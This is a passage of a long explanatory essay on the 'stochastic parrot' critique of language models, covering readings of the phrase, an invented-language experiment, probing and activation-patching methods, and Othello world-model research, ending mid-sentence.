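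The wording doesn't make clear which they meant. A few lines earlier, Bender and colleagues write that people in conversation "model each others' mental states". Models in that sense are in people's heads, which suggests they meant that language models have nothing comparable inside them. But the paper also relies on Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, which doesn't require denying that a network has structured internal states, only that such states amount to meaning. Strictly speaking, the sentence is also about the *text*, so it would still be true if the bus model contained a map that had no effect on which stop it named next.

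### Stitching by probability

The description of the parrot sounds like an account of how a language model works internally. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay critical of the phrase, takes it to describe a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state. For an n-gram model, that state is the last few words, and the model can work out the chances from a table of counts. If "open the" appears 100 times in the training text and "window" comes next 30 times, the model gives "window" a probability of 30% after "open the".

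A Transformer can't work from a table like this. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at once, so the number of possible inputs of full length is

$$50{,}000^{1024} \approx 10^{4812}$$

Almost none of these occur in any training text, so the model has to calculate probabilities for new inputs. The calculation might involve anything from crude word associations to a detailed map of a town.

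One commenter on the essay replies that Bender and colleagues knew the difference between n-gram models and Transformers, and section 6.1 of the paper does open with that contrast. They group the two together because developers train both to predict strings. On this reading, "probabilistic information about how they combine" describes what the model has learned to estimate, without specifying how. The word "haphazardly" is harder to defend. A program often picks the next token partly by chance, but the probabilities can be very specific, and the paper gives no evidence that the process that produces them is careless.

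It is also unclear how long the observed "sequences" are supposed to be. If they can be single tokens, the claim is true but trivial, because people also write by combining words they have seen before. If they are phrases or longer passages, the claim is that the model assembles its output from pieces of the training text. Researchers could test that by searching the training text for those pieces, without looking at activations.

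The phrase "without any reference to meaning" is a separate claim. Meaning in Bender and Koller's sense involves communicative intents, so even a very elaborate calculation makes no reference to it unless something connects the calculation to such intents. This part of the sentence could therefore be true of sophisticated internal machinery, which people miss when they take the whole sentence to be about crude machinery.

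### Who supplies the meaning?

Bender and colleagues write that if one side of a conversation has no meaning, the other side's understanding of the "implicit meaning" is an illusion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses this passage and, as its title indicates, disagrees. Some of the disagreement may be about whether "meaning" refers to what words mean in English or to what someone intends to communicate with them. GPT-3's biography of the mercenary leader says that he lives in Moscow. Those words have a meaning in English, and a reader who understands it is under no illusion. She would be mistaken, though, to think that someone wanted to tell her where the man lives. The word "implicit" suggests that Bender and colleagues had intended meaning in mind.

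The paper's point about readers also can't show that the model has no intent. We fill in what a writer means when we read letters from our friends, and our friends do mean something. Because we do this with any text, apparent coherence is weak evidence of an intent behind it.

In footnote 22 to this passage, Bender and colleagues write that steering a language model's output towards a certain topic or style is "not the same thing as communicative intent". Developers can steer a model by building it into a larger system, and the footnote cites a generator of sensational headlines, a program that writes comments on news articles, and Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce. The headline generator has a goal of sorts, which could be mistaken for communicative intent. They say one clear way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, "has accountability for the truth"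 of what it produces.

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that she can claim a refund after her flight, and a court makes the airline pay. The airline is now accountable for the truth of what the chatbot tells people. If this were enough for communicative intent, the ruling would have given the chatbot an intent without changing any of its weights. Accountability and intent can also occur separately in people. A newspaper may have to answer for a misprint that nobody intended, and a toddler who points at the biscuits clearly wants something, although we don't hold her responsible for the accuracy of what she says.

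Accountability is therefore a poor definition of communicative intent in Grice's sense, and the footnote makes more sense as a rough test. When a person asserts something, we can normally ask her to defend it or take it back. The headline generator can stay on topic, but there is nobody to ask about what it produces. Accountability also matters to Bender and colleagues for its own sake. In their summary of section 6, they connect the risks of synthetic text to its ability to enter conversations with nobody accountable for it, and add that accountability helps to determine what words mean as well as whether they are true. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) likewise reads the parrot critique as a refusal to infer meaning, intent or the capacity for responsibility from fluent text. We could not find out who is responsible for a sentence by measuring activations.

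### Memorisation, structure and use

Stitching pieces of text together normally produces new combinations, and Bender and colleagues do not claim that language models only repeat text they have memorised. They list memorisation as a different type of risk, because it does not depend on anyone finding the text coherent. They cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted personal information from a language model and found that larger models were more vulnerable.

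*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* calls what BERT and GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure an interesting question, and cites research that had already looked for such structure inside BERT. It does not claim that models learn nothing about it. One cited paper, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, is named after the series of steps that earlier language software went through, such as identifying parts of speech and then parsing the sentence. The objection in section 5 is that high scores on tests of understanding may not bring the field any closer to understanding. A model could contain a good deal of grammar and still be a stochastic parrot in the paper's sense, since grammar belongs to form.

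"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also does not say that language models are useless, or that no machine could ever understand language. It calls for more research aimed at understanding, and it describes speech recognition as a valuable use of language models because it can provide captions for deaf people. Near the end, it asks how to reduce the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for speech recognition. The parrot passage calls a language model itself a stochastic parrot, but here the phrase seems to describe a way of using one, which is to generate text that nobody meant. In speech recognition, the model helps to choose between possible transcriptions of what a person said, and that person meant something by it.

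## How has the phrase been read since, and which readings match the text?

Many people came across the phrase before they could read the paper. The first entries in *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's list of press coverage, are about Gebru's departure from Google and date from December 2020, three months before the paper appeared.

The phrase spread much further after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke depends on reading "stochastic parrot" as anything that picks its next words by prediction, a description that might conceivably fit people. But a stochastic parrot, as described in 2021, also lacks communicative intent and accountability, whereas Altman presumably meant something by his post and could be asked to defend it. Bender thought he had missed the point entirely,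 according to *LLM?*, Tyson's introduction to a podcast interview with her.

Over the next year, people began using the phrase to play down ChatGPT. *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes an article on the phrase's growing popularity, particularly among people who wanted to minimise what such systems could do. Bender told the article's author that some people take it as an insult to machines "that they have anthropomorphized (and maybe identified with)". Members of the American Dialect Society voted it the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

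By 2025 the phrase had come to name one side of the debate over whether language models understand. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The museum asked whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. Wikipedia's article *Stochastic parrot*, as it stood in March 2026, defines the phrase as a metaphor for systems that statistically mimic text without real understanding. This definition omits the original points that the reader supplies the meaning and that there is no speaker behind the text. It easily leads to the surface-statistics reading, on which models only recombine word patterns and have no abstract internal structure.

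### Critics who point to what is inside the models

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges reads "haphazardly stitching together" as an empirical claim that the evidence falsifies. The main evidence is a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who argued that networks trained separately on text and on images develop more similar internal representations as they get larger. Gyges concludes that the representations are structured and that the process is therefore not haphazard.

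That is a reasonable objection to "haphazardly". But Gyges also applies it to the rest of the sentence, including "without any reference to meaning", and elsewhere in the essay calls Bender and Koller's argument true by definition, so that no observation could falsify it. Both judgments can be right only if they are about different claims. Huh's result casts doubt on the claim that a text-only model has learned only surface regularities. Anyone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition will still ask whether similar structure also connects a model to the world.

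*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* disputes a cruder idea, that a language model is just a Markov chain with no meaningful internal states. It argues that Transformers learn rich representations, and that even GPT-2 had internal states no Markov process could describe.

The reply is right about the representations but wrong about the mathematics. If we treat the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read as its current state, the next token depends only on that state, so GPT-2 is a Markov chain by definition. This would be true even if it contained a perfect map of London. Findings about the model's internals can only rule out the cruder idea that it is a table of counts.

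### Seven readings

The essay separates seven claims that people make with the phrase. The table sets its verdict on each beside what the 2021 paper contains.

| Reading | Claim | The essay's verdict | Match with the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only records which tokens follow which | Refuted | Partial: "stitching together" suggests it, but the paper separates Transformers from n-gram models |
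| Unreasoning | The internal process is not reasoning, even when the answers are right | Depends on what counts as reasoning | Weak: the parrot passage is about meaning and intent |
| Optimisation artifact | Apparent skill is a brittle product of training and will fail on unfamiliar input | Weakening | Partial: section 5 discusses models that exploit accidental clues |
| Frozen knowledge | A model with fixed weights cannot revise its beliefs | No longer holds | None in the parrot passage |
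| Social normative | Using language requires being answerable for what one says | Survives, as a claim about social status | Good: the paper raises accountability repeatedly |
| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Refuted, if it is an empirical claim | Partial: the paper denies communicative intent, which is only one kind of goal |
| Spiritual | The model lacks consciousness or a soul | Impossible to refute | None |

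The essay attributes the unreasoning, optimisation-artifact and social readings to the paper, which best supports the social one. The paper doubts that models understand language, but it doesn't base that doubt on a theory of reasoning. The optimisation-artifact reading adds a prediction about unfamiliar input that the parrot passage doesn't make. A system could perform superbly on such input and still produce text that nobody meant. On frozen knowledge, Bender and colleagues worry elsewhere in the paper that models will preserve the social attitudes in old training text after a society's attitudes have changed. This worry concerns whose views a model repeats, and they don't use it to argue that the model lacks understanding.

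As a commenter on the essay points out, the list also has no separate entry for the claim that nothing connects a model's words to things outside language. This reading has the clearest support in the text. Bender and colleagues took the claim from the 2020 argument, and it is the most natural reading of "without any reference to meaning".

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, goes through the parrot passage sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜* (2026). He takes the phrase to mean roughly a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability, and grants that this may be narrower or more permissive than the original. On this reading, finding a map or a grammar in the activations could not refute the thesis, because the thesis makes no claim about either. Salvaggio also notes a weakness in the passage's stated reason, that the training data "never included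 sharing thoughts with a listener", since much of the internet consists of people doing that. He answers, as the 2020 argument did, that the text preserves the outward form of these exchanges without the intent behind them.

The essay borrows the term "conflationary alliance" from Andrew Critch for groups that agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. One person may call language models stochastic parrots because they think the models are simple, and another because nobody is accountable for what the models produce. The essay objects that such critics can switch to another version of the claim when someone refutes the first. Opponents can also exploit the ambiguity by refuting only the simplest version and claiming to have refuted them all.

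### What Mitchell and Bender have said since

Mitchell replied to the popular use of the phrase in March 2026, in a post called *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell still applies the phrase to language models, but not to "AI systems", the larger products that people build around them. A current chatbot may combine a model with a search engine, a calculator and other software, and Mitchell's point is that the 2021 description was only about the model.

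Mitchell also explains the two words. "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance in both the training procedure and the selection of each token. "Parroting" refers to the training task of predicting the next piece of a text. Mitchell says that this doesn't produce verbatim playback, and that a model uses "learned representations" to parrot smaller spans of text. So she accepts that there are representations inside a model to find. But she also describes the result of training as numerical information about the sequences in which each piece of text tends to occur, which a reader could easily take to mean that a model has only word statistics.

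According to Mitchell, the phrase was meant to name an error: we associate fluent language with intelligence, so we infer that a fluent machine is intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, in a later note, agrees that this is a real error but doubts that the phrase was coined to name it. The original paper supports Mitchell's reading. Its parrot passage explains at some length why readers see meaning in any fluent text, and the next paragraph bases several warnings on that habit.

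In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, published in May 2026, Bender writes that the phrase is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum that June, she said that the octopus, the parrot and her later phrase "synthetic text-extruding machines" were all attempts to make "what these systems actually do" vivid to outsiders.

### Can a description be wrong?

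There is a good case for Bender's position. The sentence in question is phrased as a definition, in which a language model "is a system for" doing something. We know without an experiment what developers train language models to do, because they tell us. Suppose a museum labels an old machine "a device for printing railway tickets". An engineer who opens it might find unexpectedly ingenious gears, but the label would still be correct. Likewise, no amount of structure found in a language model would change the fact that its developers trained it to predict strings, or the fact (if it is one) that no speaker meant the output.

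But a label can also be wrong. Suppose it read "a device for printing railway tickets by copying old ones at random", and the engineer opened the machine and found that it calculates each fare from a table of distances. The label would be false, even if it were called a description. Some wording in the parrot passage could be false in the same way, because it states how the system works. Examples are "haphazardly" and, on one reading, the denial of any model of the world. The passage also argues for the denial of grounding ("It can't have been, because ..."), which would be odd if it were only explaining how to use the phrase.

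So Bender's statement holds for the parts of the passage about what developers train a model to do. It also holds for the denial of meaning, if one uses "meaning" in Bender and Koller's sense and accepts their argument. It does not hold for the whole sentence. Bender could withdraw "haphazardly" and lose little, since nothing else in the paper depends on it.

Defenders of the paper can fairly complain that critics are attacking a strawman. Both papers allow for structure inside language models, so finding such structure does not refute the 2020 argument. Still, critics did not invent the surface-statistics reading. According to the slides for Bender's 2024 public lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, the only thing a language model "learns" is which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. *The AI Con*, Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, calls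 language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete".

Bender could defend both remarks as descriptions of what a model is trained to do. Predicting the next letters of a chess commentary is one task, no matter how much a system has to work out about chess to do it well. But most people who hear "nothing more than" will conclude that nothing else is happening inside the model. The fair complaint against the critics is therefore only that some of them refute the surface-statistics reading and then write as if they had also refuted the argument about meaning.

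Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that both those who use the metaphor to counter hype and those who soften the critique as models improve have misdiagnosed the problem. For Ray and Guest, the important questions are in what sense the models work and who is worse off as a result. They keep the phrase because they think it can be used to specify what people give up when they hand cognitive work to a machine. This use doesn't depend on the models performing badly, so better performance wouldn't count against it.

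### A test with invented languages

Some critics say openly that they are testing the popular reading. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) explain that, despite the title, they are concerned with a claim people often take the term to imply, rather than the term itself. This claim, which they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, is that we can ultimately explain a model's behaviour by which tokens occur together, surface-level syntax and similar patterns among symbols.

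Ordinary questions can't easily test this, because the sensible answer is usually also the statistically likely one. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore described small artificial languages to the models, without examples of correct output, and chose rules that could only be followed by producing very unlikely text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without its step-by-step "thinking". They collected 50 outputs for each of seven rules from each of these five set-ups, 1,750 in all.

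Three of the rules involved stories and pairs of letters that are rare in English. Under the first, the model wrote a story without being given the pairs. Under the second, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. Under the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeat what is in the prompt, the listed pairs should make up about the same share of the output under the second and third rules. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list, after the researchers removed stray material such as explanations in English.

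| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, thinking on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the list had a small effect on all three, but being told to use it had a very large one. Llama barely used the pairs, and its results in the second and third conditions were too close to tell apart.

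In the next two rules, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw", as in "The baker opened borrow-qw the shop". One version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. This goes against ordinary English usage, in which verbs that occur close together are usually related. In every set-up, the paired verbs were less similar with this requirement, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

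The last two rules were translation tasks, each with at least fifteen requirements to satisfy at once. In the first, "-qw" marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, which marks the past with "-jx", so a model that copies the endings will get the tenses wrong. The second task, dan-1, uses mainly digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each output from 0 to 1 by how far its short runs of characters matched those in the answer key. On dan-1, Qwen with thinking on had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes matched the key exactly. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for both OLMo and Llama.

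The results from dan-1 are more convincing than those from the first translation task, because copying from the prompt doesn't help a model on dan-1. In the first task, all five set-ups came closer to the key than random strings did, but a model could achieve that by repeating endings from the prompt in the wrong places.

To check whether Qwen could have seen something similar in training, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts. They also used a model based purely on counts of word sequences in those collections to predict how the answers to 12 versions of the translation prompts would continue. For one version, its top prediction was a token that occurred somewhere in the correct answer, but not in the right order. This is close to a direct test of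 a literal parrot, a program that looks up what followed similar words before, and the parrot failed. The check is less conclusive for Qwen and GPT-4o, whose makers have not published their training text. OLMo's training text was among the collections, but OLMo could not do dan-1.

A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that the models were still matching patterns, such as the pattern that a prompt saying "X means Y" tends to precede text in which Y replaces X. Zimmerman and colleagues agree that everything in their paper is pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes, and that there is no sharp line between surface and abstract patterns. But X and Y can be any symbols, including ones the model has never seen used that way, and a model has to apply about seventeen such patterns together to solve dan-1. Counting these as surface patterns would strip the word "surface"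 of most of its meaning and reduce the strong hypothesis to a weaker claim.

The experiment also gives some support to people who find the parrot image apt. Writing a story in the rare-letter language has only one main requirement, but four of the five set-ups did worse on it than on anything except the translations. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models struggle when they can't use familiar word forms, and conclude that superficial plausibility still strongly constrains what models write.

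The 2020 argument, however, concerns models trained purely to predict strings. Llama was the only one of the five set-ups trained that way, and it produced the weakest evidence. Zimmerman and colleagues also looked only at outputs. They infer that the models represented the instructions in some abstract way, but they do not identify the representation.

More importantly, these tasks involve only form. The prompt describes how some strings correspond to others, and the answer is another string. Bender and Koller had already said that a system might translate accurately without understanding either language. When Zimmerman and colleagues call a model's behaviour "meaning-mediated", they mean that the content of an instruction explains the behaviour better than the statistics of the words do. They leave aside whether a model could be indirectly grounded in human experience. If we tell a model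 that "jxqw" is the word for coconut in a new language, and it then uses "jxqw" correctly in twenty sentences, it has followed the instruction, but "jxqw" can refer to coconuts for the model only if "coconut" already did.

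## What would activation evidence have to show to count against the argument?

Bender and Koller expected readers to ask whether a neural network's internal representations are meaning too. They grant that these representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but argue that the representations are not meaning itself. In their view, the representations are not standing meanings because they have no interpretation, and they are not communicative intents because they are not enough to build a coconut catapult correctly.

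The catapult is too strict a test of intent, because Priya can want Tom to open the window even if both her arms are in plaster. A fairer test would check whether the state picks out coconuts and rope, so that a system with suitable eyes and limbs could act on it.

The demand for an interpretation gives a clearer standard. A standing meaning has to connect a sentence to the conditions under which it is true, so a critic would have to find states that are about windows and whether they are open, and show that the model pairs those states with the right sentences. It is not enough that researchers can label one pattern of activations "open" and another "closed", because that interpretation would come from the researchers, just as a printed book's meaning comes from its readers on Harnad's account. Bender and Koller set this standard in their reply, but they offer no separate argument that neural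 representations lack interpretations of their own.

### Four possible findings

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the model must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible in principle for them to misrepresent it. Bender and Koller's standard also requires the activations to be about something outside the text.

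Take the imaginary model that has seen only lists of a town's bus stops, and suppose that a river runs through the town. Researchers might find any of the following, and each is harder to establish than the one before:

1. They can decode from the activations which side of the river a stop is on.
2. The model uses this information. If they change the activations so that a northern stop looks southern, it goes on to name southern stops.
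3. The activations can be wrong. The model makes a bad prediction after Ferry Road because its activations put Ferry Road on the wrong side.
4. The activations are about the river and the town, and not just about patterns in the lists.

If the model uses the information, that counts against the surface-statistics reading, because the model is then more than a record of which names follow which, even though it must have learned the information from the statistics of the lists. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise holds that evidence of representations counts against the parrot passage only if "stitching together" means drawing output from a learned look-up table.

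A defender might reply that the table is fuzzy, meaning that it matches new inputs to similar old ones. A translation program that has never seen "kitty" could match it to "kitten" because they share the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman answers that such a program represents letter pairs, so a fuzzy table still uses representations. That seems right, but letter pairs are form, so representing them is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument.

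### How to train a probe

Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build up a long catalogue of what activations contain, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. To see how a probe works, suppose that the bus model produces only two numbers for each stop, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Researchers look up on a map which side of the river each stop is on, and train a probe to compute

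$$p(\text{north}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's own weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, so that it gives a higher probability to the right side. It leaves the bus model alone. Suppose the weights end up as 2, −1 and 0. The researchers then test the probe on stops that it did not see in training, such as these two:

| Stop | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $2h_1 - h_2$ | Probability of north | True side | Loss in bits |
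|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% | North | 0.11 |
| Castle Street | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 27% | South | 0.45 |

The loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the true side, so a confident right answer costs little. The average here is 0.28 bits. Harding uses this average to measure how much information the activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$:

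$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If half of the stops are north of the river, someone who knows nothing about a stop has one bit of uncertainty about which side it is on. Once we know the activations, the remaining uncertainty can't be greater than the probe's expected loss. If the loss averages 0.28 bits over all such stops, the activations carry at least 0.72 bits of information about the side, and a better probe might detect more.

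### When the probe does the work

Activations preserve nearly everything in the input, so a powerful enough probe can often compute the answer itself. If the researchers had tested their probe on new routes rather than new stops, stops such as Mill Lane would have appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe could then have succeeded by identifying each stop and giving the side it had learned for that stop in training. Its success would show only that the activations encode which stop is in the input.

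Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In the bus example, the researchers would toss a coin for each stop, label every occurrence of that stop with the result, and train a second probe on these labels. No map of the town could help this probe, so it could only succeed by memorising the labels. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

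They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. Some of the probes were linear, which means they multiplied the activations by weights and added up the results, as in the example. The others had an intermediate layer, which let them compute more complicated functions.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
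| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Intermediate layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Intermediate layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost anything. On a second task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, a probe of that size did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Low selectivity makes high accuracy poor evidence that the property is present in the activations, but it doesn't prove that the property is missing.

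The choice of control also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task. It argues that the random task may therefore be trivial and unlike language, since the best strategy is to memorise the labels. Researchers can also design a control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves that shortcut but removes any other link between activations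 and labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another useful comparison is with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a probe finds the river just as well in an untrained bus model, the trained one hasn't learned anything about the river that the probe could not have derived from the stop names.

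Even a probe that passes these checks may have found a feature that merely correlates with the property. Yetman discusses an experiment by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose probes could tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a Llama model. When they tested the same probes on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth only in the original datasets. Yetman replies that an indirect correlation can still be useful, since cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, and the brain uses them to detect objects. But the probe can't show whether the model uses the correlation in that way.

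### Does the model use the information?

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that later computation uses it. To test the second claim, researchers have to change the activations. They could move Mill Lane's activation from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0), where the probe gives a 50% probability of north, or further to (−0.1, 1.3), where it gives 18%. If the model uses the information, its predictions should get worse after the first change, and it should start to predict southern stops after the second.

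Harding's version of the test is stricter. The change must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows which probe best resembles the way the rest of the model reads the activations. It must also leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged. In one of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If BERT loses this preference when we remove the information that "man" is singular, it may have been using that information, or we may have accidentally scrambled its analysis of the whole sentence.

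A large change can also push activations to values the model never normally computes, which makes almost any output worse. To check for this, researchers can compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. A specific change that was predicted in advance, such as a switch to southern stops, is also more convincing than a general decline in output quality.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model wasn't using the information because an intervention had no effect. Yetman compares this with a house that a grease fire and lightning set alight at the same moment. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, although both were causes. Neural networks often contain such backups, but researchers can check for them by running the same input again with several parts disabled at once.

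Many experiments use activation patching, in which researchers replace the output of one component with its output on a different prompt. Changing one component at a time can miss the way two of them work together. Suppose components A and B normally have the values 1 and 2, changing A does not affect B, and the model's score for an answer includes the term

$$5(a - 1)(b - 2)$$

This term is zero when either component has its normal value, so no single patch would reveal it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves a more general version of this result that covers cases where B responds to A. The paper also tests a known circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the median run, changing an earlier component altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of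 its typical size. Single patches would have been a good guide to this circuit, but researchers could only have known this by trying both changes together.

*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, lists other assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, such as that a patch does not activate a circuit that normally plays no part. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a chatbot's refusals to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations at a layer predict refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but we can't yet say that the layer represents or computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusals, we can say that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of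 prompts.

These limits matter less for testing the surface-statistics reading than for fully explaining how a model works. To refute the claim that the bus model contains no abstract structure, researchers need only one state that has the predicted effect, and good reason to think that it tracks the side of the river and not, say, which company runs the bus. They don't need to show that this is the model's only mechanism or that it works everywhere.

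### Errors in the model and errors in the probe

Harding's third criterion is about mistakes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word.

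Yetman doesn't think that a definition of representation needs this criterion. In Yetman's example, a driver who keeps to the motorways does fine with a map that gets everything else wrong, so errors in a map need not lead to failure. But the rest of the map is still wrong, so the example shows that a misrepresentation can be harmless, not that a representation might be incapable of error. The capacity for error is worth keeping as a criterion in the dispute about meaning, because a state that could never be wrong would be more like Grice's measles spots than the conductor's three rings.

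Mistakes also make a probe's results harder to interpret. Suppose a probe gets the side of the river right for 85% of stops and does much worse on a control task. The activations then carry information about the river. But the errors weaken the claim that the model has an accurate map, and they may weaken the claim that this map explains the model's success. If the model predicts a possible next stop 99% of the time, either the probe is missing some of the information or the model gets some of its answers in another way.

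A probe can miss information because it is too simple or because researchers trained it to detect the wrong property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear probes failed to detect whether a piece was black or white, but could detect whether it was "mine" or "yours". A single failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, but repeated failures with many kinds of probe are stronger evidence.

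The errors might instead be the model's, and Harding's test can help to distinguish them from the probe's. Researchers can correct the activations for the stops that the probe gets wrong. If the model's predictions improve, the model represented those stops as being on the wrong side. If the predictions don't change, the probe may have misread the activations, or the model may not use them at that point. Harding accepts that representation is a matter of degree and that the threshold depends on what we are trying to explain.

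This noise does little to support the 2020 argument, because an inaccurate representation can still be about its subject, as medieval maps of Britain were despite getting the coastline badly wrong. Conversely, even a probe that read the side of the river perfectly would leave open whether the activations are about the river.

### The town or the lists?

Suppose a misprint in every list in the training text puts Ferry Road on a southern route, although the road is north of the river. The trained model predicts the lists perfectly, and its activations put Ferry Road in the south. Those activations are wrong if they are about the town but right if they are about the lists. Probes and interventions would give the same results in either case, because the activations and the outputs are the same.

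Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the part of a network that represents something from what it represents. Researchers can often locate that part by experiment. To say what it represents, they also need a theory of what makes a state about cats, for example, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models represent real-world entities or only the distributional properties of words. Harding's criteria do not settle what a state is about, and Yetman explicitly stays neutral on that question.

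According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if representing means carrying information, there is "no special barrier" to language models representing the world. The bus model's activations carry information about the river because the lists do. On such a theory, a successful probe is strong evidence that the activations are about the town, although the theory must also explain why they aren't about the lists, which they track even more closely. Someone who thinks a state can only be about a river through perception or action will accept all the measurements and still say that the model has only form.

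## Do models trained only to predict text or symbols build a model of the world?

Researchers have run experiments like the imaginary bus-stop one on real networks. They have trained some networks only on lists of board-game moves or small computer programs, and they have looked inside models trained on ordinary text for information about where cities are and what boxes contain. They are usually looking for what they call a world model, meaning internal states that track some domain and that the network uses to produce its output. The results bear on the parrot passage's claims that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" and that the model is "haphazardly stitching together" sequences.

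A network can track one part of a domain accurately and use rules of thumb for the rest, as several of the networks in these experiments seem to do. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) leaves out this mixed case when it describes the debate as whether language models are stochastic parrots or have emergent world models.

### Othello from a list of moves

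In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player flips any line of the opponent's discs that she traps between two of her own, and every legal move must trap at least one disc. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't read the current board directly from a list of the squares played.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. They gave it no rules, no board and no information about which squares were adjacent. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02% on games absent from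 its training data.

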